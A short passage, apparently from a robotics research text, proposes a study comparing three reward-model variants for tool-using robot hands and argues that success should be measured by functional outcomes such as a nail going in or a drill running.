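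Such a study would need at least three versions of the reward model. One would receive information only about the objects, one would add fingertip positions and contacts relative to the objects, and one would add the full hand pose, translated to each robot's joints. The tasks should include some where any grip works and some that require a particular one. The study should measure success by whether the nail goes in or the drill runs, since a robot can move a hammer along the right path and still be unable to use it.
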